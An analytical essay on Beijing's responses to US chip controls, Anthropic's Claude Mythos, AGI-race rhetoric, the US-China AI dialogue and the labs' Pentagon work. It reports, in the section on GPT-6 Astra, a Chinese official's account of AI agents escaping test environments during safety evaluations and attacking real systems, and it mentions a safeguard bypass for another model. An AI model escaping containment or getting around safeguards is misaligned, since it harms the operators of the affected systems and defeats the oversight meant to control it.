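Washington presented the controls partly as a military measure from the start. The title of the October 2022 rule includes the words "Supercomputer and Semiconductor End Use", which reflects American worry about weapons modelling. When Washington blacklisted 80 companies in March 2025, more than 50 of them Chinese, it said they had sought advanced know-how in supercomputing, AI and quantum technology for military purposes.

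The controls are a fairly believable signal that Washington wants to keep the PLA behind, because American companies lost money on them. According to Jin and colleagues, the H20 restrictions alone led Nvidia to record a charge of several billion dollars for unsold inventory.

Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China for a 25% fee made the military explanation for the controls harder to believe, because a government convinced that the chip would strengthen the PLA would be unlikely to allow its sale. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, said he could not "possibly fathom" how four American departments could certify that the exports served national security.

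Chinese officials publicly treat the American military rationale for the controls as a pretext. Guo accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, and The Cairo Review essay argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. But a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers found that entities affiliated with China's military had tried to buy H200s through unofficial channels, so the American worry had some basis. Even if Chinese officials privately accepted that, they would have good reason to deny it, because admitting that the chips helped the PLA would strengthen the American case for the controls.

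Cai's interview suggests that at least some Chinese experts take the military motive seriously. She says the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies ask whether a technology would help China's military modernisation, and tend to favour restricting it early even if it has great commercial value. She says the Treasury and the Commerce Department have other priorities as well. On her account, the controls combine military and economic aims, and a strong Chinese reaction could be a response to either.

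The effects of the chip controls and the labs' contracts are difficult to compare, because even if Beijing reacted only to the controls, it would partly be reacting to American military intentions. But Beijing learned from the controls mainly what Washington wanted to keep from the PLA, and much less about how American forces would use AI themselves.

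## How Beijing has responded to American frontier models

Beijing's response to a new American model shows how it reacts to capability more directly than its response to chip controls does, because a lab can release a model without Washington taking any action against China. The best test so far is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. If a commercial model can alarm Beijing without a military contract, Mythos should have done so.

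### What Mythos could do and who could use it

Mythos is a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, Anthropic said that some of these skills came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. The model found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a common video program. Engineers could set it to work in the evening and wake to a working attack program, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*.

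*Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026), published in May by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, describes how Mythos did in a British test. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, completed 16. The older model could already do half of the attack, but an intruder who stops halfway does much less damage than one who sometimes finishes.

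Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave a version of the model to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses first. The American government and more than 40 organisations had access by May, according to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a New York Times report. Anthropic does not offer its models in China.

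Some specialists thought the alarm was excessive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, often at lower cost. Martin (2026) wrote in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that reports of software flaws had reached record levels by mid-September, but nobody had yet observed a matching rise in attacks. Chinese fears of Mythos mostly concerned what someone might do with it.

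### Analysts and security companies, April to June

The first Chinese reactions came from the technology press and were more admiring than frightened. ChinaTalk found a "slightly-grudging esteem" and few commentators who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, worried that the best models might never again be available for anyone to buy, which would stop trailing labs from training on their outputs or even learning how they solved problems. The writer joked that Anthropic could now collect protection money from companies that shared its values. Some commentators argued that Project Glasswing put China at a disadvantage, while others reassured readers that nobody was about to empty their WeChat wallets.

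Some of these outlets were sympathetic to Anthropic, especially after its dispute with the Pentagon. That fits the view that military ties affect how Chinese people see a lab. But these journalists have no responsibility for defending Chinese power grids, and they were writing for programmers and founders, many of whom use Claude despite its nickname of "anti-China AI".

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, on 15 April. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that he described the military use of AI as an important front in great-power competition. His article was probably not a response to Mythos, which was eight days old, because a long article in a party journal is likely to take longer than that to write and approve. The Iran war had been going on since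 the end of February, long enough to have influenced it.

Later that month, someone from a Chinese think tank urged Anthropic's representatives to give Beijing access to Mythos, and they refused. The exchange took place at a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The request was unofficial, but informal talks of this kind often prepare the way for official ones. It alarmed officials on the White House's National Security Council, and some people in the Trump administration took it as a sign that Beijing would try every route to the model. They may have been right, but a government that wanted to check its own networks for weaknesses would have made the same request. The episode suggests that people in China valued Mythos, but it is weaker evidence of what they wanted it for.

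The market research firm IDC China called Mythos a serious threat to Chinese companies, according to Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian summary of the New York Times report. One commentator said China was sharpening swords while its opponent set up a machine gun.

In June the language became even more military when Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, told a conference in Beijing that Mythos was a "cyber nuclear weapon". He said it had sped up the discovery of flaws a hundredfold and praised the Americans for using Glasswing to strengthen their defences (OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*). His company has since built rival tools and presented them as a deterrent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*.

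Zhou and NSFOCUS both sell protection against cyberattacks, and their largest customers are often state bodies, so Chinese officials were hearing about Mythos from people who gain from frightening them. Those people could still be right about the model, and the industry would have had less to warn about if it had been weaker.

### What officials feared by August

The best evidence about the government itself is an August Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to the report, which The Business Times carried as *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, officials in Beijing saw that the United States could use models like Mythos as an offensive weapon. They also asked why Anthropic would not let China use the models for normal purposes.

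Chinese officials were drawing up responses in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, as it had threatened to do after accusing them of copying American models. The options included sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to one of China's restricted-entity lists. Beijing was not preparing to act against Anthropic immediately, and neither option would have hurt the company much because it does no business in China.

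Beijing planned to retaliate only if Chinese companies were harmed, and it seems to have treated Mythos itself as a reason to worry rather than an offence to punish. It had also retaliated for harm to Chinese companies in June, when it placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, after the Pentagon added Alibaba, BYD and others to a list of firms that it says support the Chinese military. Beijing's retaliation is therefore an incomplete guide to its fears, because it does not reflect its concern about Mythos.

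American officials also noticed that some Chinese officials had begun to talk privately about forms of arms control for AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said the Chinese realised "there is a gap in capability". He contrasted their willingness to discuss AI with their unwillingness to engage with Washington on nuclear weapons and missile defence.

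The size of that gap is a poor guide to Beijing's alarm, however. In May, some American officials thought that Mythos and OpenAI's newest model had extended the American lead from about six months to between nine months and a year. By August, American experts were putting it at six months or less, and the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released a model said to rival some of the best American ones. Beijing's anxiety still seems to have grown over the summer, which suggests that being behind was not its main concern. These estimates are rough and come from different people. Chinese officials may also have needed months to understand what Mythos could do, and a model that can break into a power grid is dangerous to its owner's rivals even if they will have a similar one within months.

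### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September Chen Yixin published the most detailed account so far of how Beijing sees the risks of AI. It appeared on the WeChat account of *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of China's internet regulator, and named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, in Chinese and English (Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). OpenAI adapted GPT-5.5-Cyber for security work and made it more capable and more permissive in June.

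Chen described six risks. The summaries below follow the long Chinese extracts in etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026).

| Chen's order | Risk | His explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up division |
| 2 | Cyberattack | Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a stage at which AI makes attacks much cheaper and easier |
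| 3 | Spying and leaks | Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products |
| 4 | Monopoly | Certain countries use blacklists, technology controls and closed models to hold others back |
| 5 | Social order | Opaque algorithms and corrupted data can amplify bias and make it unclear who is responsible |
| 6 | Warfare | AI went from a supporting part to a key one in the Iran war |

The risks Chen lists include all the suspected causes of Beijing's anxiety: the power of the models (second), American technology controls (fourth) and military use (sixth). Anyone who quotes only one of them can make Chen seem to support almost any view of what drives Beijing.

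The first risk fits none of those views well. Deepfakes and fake accounts require neither a frontier model nor a Pentagon contract. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), another Spanish version of New York Times reporting, Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of a fake video of Xi announcing something he never said. A cheap model that anyone can download could produce one. Chinese doctrine also treats the party's hold on power as the foundation of national security, so Chen would probably have put political security first whatever American labs had done that year. For the same reason, the fact that he listed warfare sixth doesn't show that he considers it the least important.

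Chen was more specific about cyber risks. He wrote that AI was bringing "vulnerability industrialization", meaning the discovery of software flaws in bulk, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He described the two models as recent products of American technology companies. In the passage that names them, he did not mention the Pentagon or claim that anyone had used either model against China. He also did not discuss China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies.

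The Ministry of State Security had spoken publicly about AI before this article. In June it warned about "AI transfer stations", services that resell access to Chinese and foreign models and sometimes leak their customers' data (Sinocism's *‘AI Transfer Stations’*). Before Mythos existed, Liu reported in *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure* that Chen had used the same magazine to warn about cyberattacks, data leaks and AI-driven "cognitive warfare". The article therefore can't be the ministry's first public statement on AI, which is what the Financial Times called it, according to Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*.

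In September 2025, Chen wrote in the magazine that countries suppressing China's technology industry and blocking its international cooperation were the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity (Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). A year later that complaint came fourth, and two American models had become his leading examples of a cyber threat. His main concern seems to have shifted from technology controls to the capability of American models. But the 2025 article was about cybersecurity in general and the 2026 one was about AI, so the change of subject may explain part of the difference.

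Chen also asked for stronger party leadership over AI, a national platform to monitor its risks, and more research on Chinese chips and software, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. His ministry would presumably gain from some of this. He did not ask Chinese companies to slow down, although his article came out a day after Amodei called on the industry to do so. The magazine printed it in its eighth issue of 2026, which suggests he had finished it before Amodei's essay appeared.

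Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, reads the article as a sign that China regards foreign models as an active threat and sees AI safety in terms of its rivalry with the United States. Chan reads it as a broader warning that AI is changing the kinds of danger China faces and that China needs to use AI to fix its own weaknesses. Both readings fit the text, but Chan's is more compatible with Chinese officials worrying about a model regardless of who owns it.

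### Alarm about a company the Pentagon had blacklisted

After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in March, Chinese officials became more worried about the company than they had ever been, because of a model it had announced as a commercial product. If military contracts were the main source of Beijing's fears, the break should have made Anthropic less worrying. This is the strongest piece of evidence that a powerful model is enough to alarm Beijing.

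Chen's mention of GPT-5.5-Cyber is slight further evidence that Beijing is more concerned about the models themselves than about the labs' military contracts. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic had fought them, which gave Chen a reason to treat OpenAI as the worse of the two. He instead cited both companies' models as examples of the same danger.

Beijing's attitude to Chinese models also supports this view. Bloomberg reported in August that officials have talked to Alibaba and other companies about limiting the risks of their increasingly powerful systems. A social-media account linked to the state broadcaster proposed releasing future models in tiers, with less access to the more dangerous ones. No Chinese lab works for the Pentagon, so these worries must come from what the models can do. But they are as much about criminals and accidents as about another state, so they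 only partly reflect fear of the United States.

The case would be stronger if Mythos had been announced later. The announcement came only five weeks after the Pentagon's formal designation, which left little time for any relief in Beijing to show. Officials could have been slightly reassured in March and much more alarmed in April, and an outsider would have seen only the alarm.

The quarrel was also less reassuring than it seemed, because neither of the limits Anthropic had insisted on ruled out breaking into Chinese networks, which Mythos had made people in Beijing worry about.

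### The military kept using Mythos

The blacklisting did not keep Mythos away from the armed forces. The New York Times reported in August that the National Security Agency, the Defense Department's electronic spying service, still had permission to use Anthropic's products. Current and former officials said the agency was testing how well Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". The Air Force told contractors in July to remove Anthropic's software from weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month told them to disregard the order for now.

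Beijing had reason to suspect this before that report, because it was public by May that the American government had the model, and an intelligence service would expect its American counterpart to try it. The fear Bloomberg described, of Mythos as an offensive weapon, is about the American state, since Apple and JPMorganChase would not use it to attack China.

Beijing does not appear to need to see the Pentagon and a lab in open partnership before it worries about the lab's model. It worried about Mythos even though the Pentagon and the lab that made the model were suing each other. Because Mythos had a military user, however, it does not show how Beijing responds to a model without one. AlphaGo came closer to such a case in 2016, when it unsettled Chinese officers by winning a board game.

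Capability alarmed Beijing only in combination with a belief that the American government would use whatever it could get, and a formal ban did nothing to weaken that belief. This supports the argument that the contracts add little, though not for the reason its supporters usually give. It is less clear where Chinese officials got the belief. It was already a common assumption in Chinese writing before 2025, but a year of contracts, classified deployments and reports from Venezuela and Iran could have strengthened it before Mythos appeared.

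The speed of military adoption has the same effect. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had recently begun using a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The official was defending the Pentagon against criticism that it was slow, but a Chinese planner who believed the claim would have to treat the release of a new American model as a military event, whatever the company said it was for.

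### Closed access and Anthropic's politics

Beijing was reacting both to what Mythos could do and to the decision to keep it from China. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders if they get it before attackers do. American companies in Project Glasswing could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems, while Tencent and China's state banks had to wait for others to find flaws. Nobody in Glasswing was checking WeChat, although repairs to shared software such as FFmpeg protect Chinese users too.

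In early September, a small team in California said it had used AI to build a program that could spread through WeChat and take over millions of accounts. The work did not come from a major lab or the US government. It would have made Chinese officials nervous in any case, but being shut out of the best defensive tools made the problem harder to fix.

The American government made the exclusion official in June, when it told Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States (The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026)). Anthropic believed the government was responding to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had already used the method, but the evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House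 had not raised Chinese access with it (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Two weeks later the Commerce Department let the company supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

The June order, which involved no defence contract, showed Beijing that Washington could decide within days who may use a private company's model. A Chinese official who had doubted that the American state controlled its labs could have learned more from the order than from any Pentagon contract. The order came between the April announcement and the anxieties that Bloomberg reported in August.

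Beijing might also have worried less about a model with the same abilities from a company friendlier to China than Anthropic. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, cut off companies under Chinese control in September 2025, and has accused Chinese developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team, of improperly using Claude's outputs to train their own models. Its chief executive has called the Chinese Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. Chen also mentioned OpenAI, which suggests that he was thinking of more than Anthropic's hostility. But OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber model, so neither case shows how Beijing would react to an equally powerful American model that China could use.

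### Wu Xinbo's worry about data

Wu Xinbo, who directs Fudan University's Center for American Studies, gave Bloomberg another explanation for the concern about Anthropic. He said it was part of a wider anxiety about American AI companies, which can collect their customers' data and share it with the US government or military. No other named Chinese expert has linked that summer's alarm to the American armed forces as clearly.

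Wu's concern is about the link to the companies rather than what Mythos can do. Even a mediocre model would worry Wu if enough Chinese people typed secrets into it, and many use foreign models. Anthropic said in September that Moonshot AI had been passing its users' questions to Claude, including material from video surveillance with ties to the Chinese military. Chen's third risk covers the same problem. In July, the industry ministry warned of a security risk in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

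Military contracts could make this fear worse, because a company that works for the Pentagon has more reason to share what it learns and more people to share it with. But the fear doesn't depend on those contracts. American officials made much the same accusation against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, without needing to find a contract between its owner and the PLA. Wu is a scholar explaining his government's mood to a foreign reporter, and he did not say the labs' defence work had caused it.

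### GPT-6 Astra and agents that break out

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. It should be a useful comparison with Mythos, because it is a stronger model from a company on good terms with the Pentagon. If contracts make Beijing more afraid of a lab's products, Astra should have alarmed Beijing more than Mythos did.

No Chinese official appears to have singled out Astra, or any later American model, as Chen singled out Mythos. This is only weak evidence against the view that military contracts drive Beijing's sense of threat, because Chen had probably finished his article before Astra came out, and Beijing wanted a friendly atmosphere for Xi's meeting with Trump on 24 September. Mythos also came first, and a second model that can break into networks is less surprising than the one that showed it was possible, even if the second is better at it.

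Officials had meanwhile begun to talk about a different danger, losing control of AI. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration warned that leading models had become much better at finding security flaws, which disrupted the usual approach of fixing flaws as they come to light. In the same passage she described recent incidents at several technology giants in which AI agents had escaped their test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real systems (Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026)). She called for vigilance against an extreme loss of control. On 14 September her agency published a new version of China's AI governance framework, which also treats loss of control as a core risk.

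Wang listed five kinds of risk. One was "technological hegemony", which she illustrated with export controls and with false test reports meant to discredit other countries' models. None was the military use of AI. The omission is not surprising, since she was opening a public campaign on network security, but she is another Chinese official who found American models and controls alarming without mentioning the Pentagon.

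Experts who spoke to AFP after Astra's release also talked about hacking and accidents. Brian Tse, head of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said that jumps in capability, incidents that served as "warning shots" and the automation of AI development had made the subject a higher priority for Beijing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the two governments were coming to a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks, but added that China feared Washington would use "security" to hold back Chinese technology. Both comments appear in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026).

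An AI agent could attack a hospital by accident, even if no government meant harm. The more Chinese officials worry about such accidents, the less their alarm about American models shows how they judge American intentions. They will have the same worry about Chinese models as those models catch up.

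## Whether talk of an AGI race alarms Beijing

Mythos could alarm Chinese officials who had no opinion about AGI, because it was already able to break into computer networks. American officials and executives have often described something much bigger, an AGI race whose winner would gain a lasting advantage over every other country.

Talk of an AGI race could raise Beijing's sense of threat in three ways. Chinese leaders might agree that AGI is near and decisive, and fear losing. They might doubt this but take the talk as proof that Washington wants to hold China down. Or they might care only about the policies it helps produce, such as chip controls.

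An end to American politicians' talk of a race would make Beijing feel much safer only if it had been treating that talk as proof of American intentions. Leaders who believed in AGI would still see the labs trying to build it, and leaders who cared about policy would still face the chip controls.

### What American officials and lab leaders have said

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

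Later claims were made in public, where Beijing could hear them. Most of the examples below come from Transformer or Rendall and colleagues, and the last is from a speech reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Allied countries should build powerful AI quickly and restrict rivals' access to chips |
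| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress | The government should start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" (a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to Trump) |
| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan | The United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI |
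| August 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | The country needs actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals" |
| September 2026 | Donald Trump | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" |
| November 2026 | Donald Trump, speaking in Shenzhen | The United States is the world leader in "super intelligence" |

These speakers mean different things by an AI race. Amodei and the commission meant reaching very powerful AI first. Several of Trump's advisers reject that idea. Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and David Sacks said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Trump uses "super intelligence" in his speeches as his preferred name for AI in general.

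### What Chinese leaders seem to believe about AGI

Chinese plans treat AI mainly as a technology to use throughout the economy. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the *People's Daily*, the state planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which gave lasting dominance to the first country to have it.

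The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a versatile tool more than a machine that surpasses people. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. That fits the doubts about imminent AGI that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported among Chinese policy advisers.

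Some Chinese executives, including the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, say they want AGI. But they have far less money to spend on it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argues that true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

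But low spending is poor evidence of what the leaders believe. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI points out that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. A Chinese leader convinced that AGI would be decisive might still promote cheap applications because chip controls left few other options.

The government's failure to concentrate its chips is stronger evidence. China has too few chips to supply every lab, so if Beijing thought that the first lab to reach AGI would decide the contest, it would have a strong reason to give most of them to one or two labs. Transformer reports no concerted effort to do this.

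That assessment is from spring 2026, and some contrary signs have appeared since. Officials began to warn about losing control of AI after American AI agents escaped their test environments. On 19 November Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Rendall and colleagues also cite a possible exception to the general pattern, an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

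These are signs that Beijing takes powerful AI more seriously than its industrial plans suggest. But a government can fear that AI agents will escape human control without believing that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument and the best reply

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, goes further than saying that Chinese leaders are unconvinced. In *The most dangerous fiction*, a 2026 book chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

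The American record gives Ó hÉigeartaigh a good deal of support. Technology companies have used China to argue against almost every rule they disliked. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. Transformer's article is not independent support, because its author and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the research paper it is based on.

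China is competing hard for leadership in AI, whatever its leaders think about superintelligence. Its 2017 plan set that goal publicly, long before most American politicians had heard of AGI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. If Chinese labs stay several months behind the American frontier, American labs have a real competitor.

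Secrecy also limits what Ó hÉigeartaigh can prove, because a government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would have good reason to keep that quiet. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public", but add that they also do not see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

The reply counts against the view that the whole rivalry is an American invention. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim about superintelligence, which still fits the Chinese plans better than the alternative does.

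Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about where the story came from, Beijing could still find it frightening. Chinese officials do not have to believe in a race to AGI to worry that Americans believe in one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China, which does not seem to be racing now, may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

### Talk as evidence of American intentions

One piece of testimony suggests that race rhetoric affects debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting complained that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. People who want China to slow down have to explain why it should do so when the United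 States is promising to win the race.

This is one person's remark, passed on by an American who dislikes the race story. But the effect it describes could occur even if no one in Beijing believed in AGI.

Beijing should learn little about American intentions from most race rhetoric, because a politician who meant China no harm would say much the same. Sacks calls this an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A Chinese analyst who knows this should give a slogan about winning the AI war about as little weight as a Pentagon order for office software.

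The strategy Amodei described in 2024 is harder to dismiss. Authoritarian countries would get AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a superior military equipped with AI. For the Communist Party, this is a threat to its hold on power, made publicly by one of the most prominent people in the industry. Amodei was not speaking for the government, but the Biden administration's approach to chips reflected similar thinking.

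David Sacks's remark about the American technology stack may have given Chinese officials another reason to distrust the offer of H200 chips, because buying them would help Washington achieve that aim.

### A dialogue with two names

The two governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to meet again by the end of November.

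After Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise nearly identical. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

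Beijing politely declined to rename a technology. It did not refuse to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense of a machine far cleverer than people, because Trump was not using the word in that sense.

The agenda is better evidence of Beijing's priorities. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it listed three subjects for the November talks: a shared definition of major risks, rules for reporting models that escape control, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI governance. None of these would limit how fast the leader could go, which a government might be expected to ask for if it thought it was losing a decisive race. Beijing could still raise such a limit in private.

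Little of this was settled by late November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the hotline.

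Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, then described the agreement more narrowly as covering "major" operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

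The second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

### Beijing's reactions to words and to rules

Events in the autumn of 2026 allow a rough comparison of how Beijing responds to American talk and to American policy. In mid-September Trump said that whoever won AI would win, and within about ten days Chinese negotiators held the first AI dialogue with his Treasury secretary. In November the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures a day after Washington's new rule on overseas data centres. Trump then boasted about American leadership while in China, and Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. Four days later Beijing extended its suspension of the mineral bans.

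Zhou Mi, the commerce ministry researcher, said that China's response would depend on how American actions affected its interests, especially those of Chinese companies (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). The new rule could affect them a great deal, far more than a speech would. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

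Beijing's conduct therefore best supports the view that race rhetoric matters because of the policies it helps produce. Some evidence, mostly from the Shanghai meeting, suggests that Chinese people also take the rhetoric as a sign of hostile intentions. There is least evidence that Beijing believes AGI is imminent and will be decisive. But Beijing's restraint is an imperfect guide to its fears, as it was with Mythos. Xi wanted stable relations with Washington before a party congress in 2027, and he would have gained nothing by protesting about a boast.

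Talk of an AGI race is also less closely tied to American policy than it sounds. The first broad chip controls came in October 2022, before most of the public statements about AGI. They owed more to specialists' existing concern about China's progress. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a government panel chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that this progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Under Trump, similar talk about winning has accompanied both looser and stricter limits on chip sales.

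The same commission recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial AI companies. The AI Action Plan, released the same month the department announced its awards to the four labs, called for the government, especially the Pentagon, to buy AI faster. If talk of a race alarms Beijing mainly because of the policies it leads to, those policies include the military contracts.

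## How Beijing has responded to the labs' military work

Chinese officials rarely complain in public about the labs' work for the Pentagon. Their best-known complaint came on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the Iran war, when defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned that military AI could one day make the world of *The Terminator* real. The film reference drew headlines, but his objection is less clear.

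### What Jiang Bin was asked

Jiang Bin is a senior colonel and the deputy head of the ministry's information bureau. According to the ministry's bilingual transcript, an unnamed reporter asked him in one question both about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and about the heavy American use of AI tools against Venezuela and Iran. Neither of them mentioned Anthropic, OpenAI or any contract.

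He criticised "the unrestricted application of AI by the military", the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, AI's excessive influence on decisions in war, and algorithms with power over life and death. He said all this weakened ethics and accountability and could lead to "technological runaway". China also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance".

Only the objection to unrestricted application is about the Pentagon's terms. The other three are about what armed forces do with AI, and the one about sovereignty is a complaint about the United States seizing a president and bombing Iran. He did not object to a military buying models from private companies. That objection would have been awkward for the ministry because China's own forces buy AI from hundreds of suppliers.

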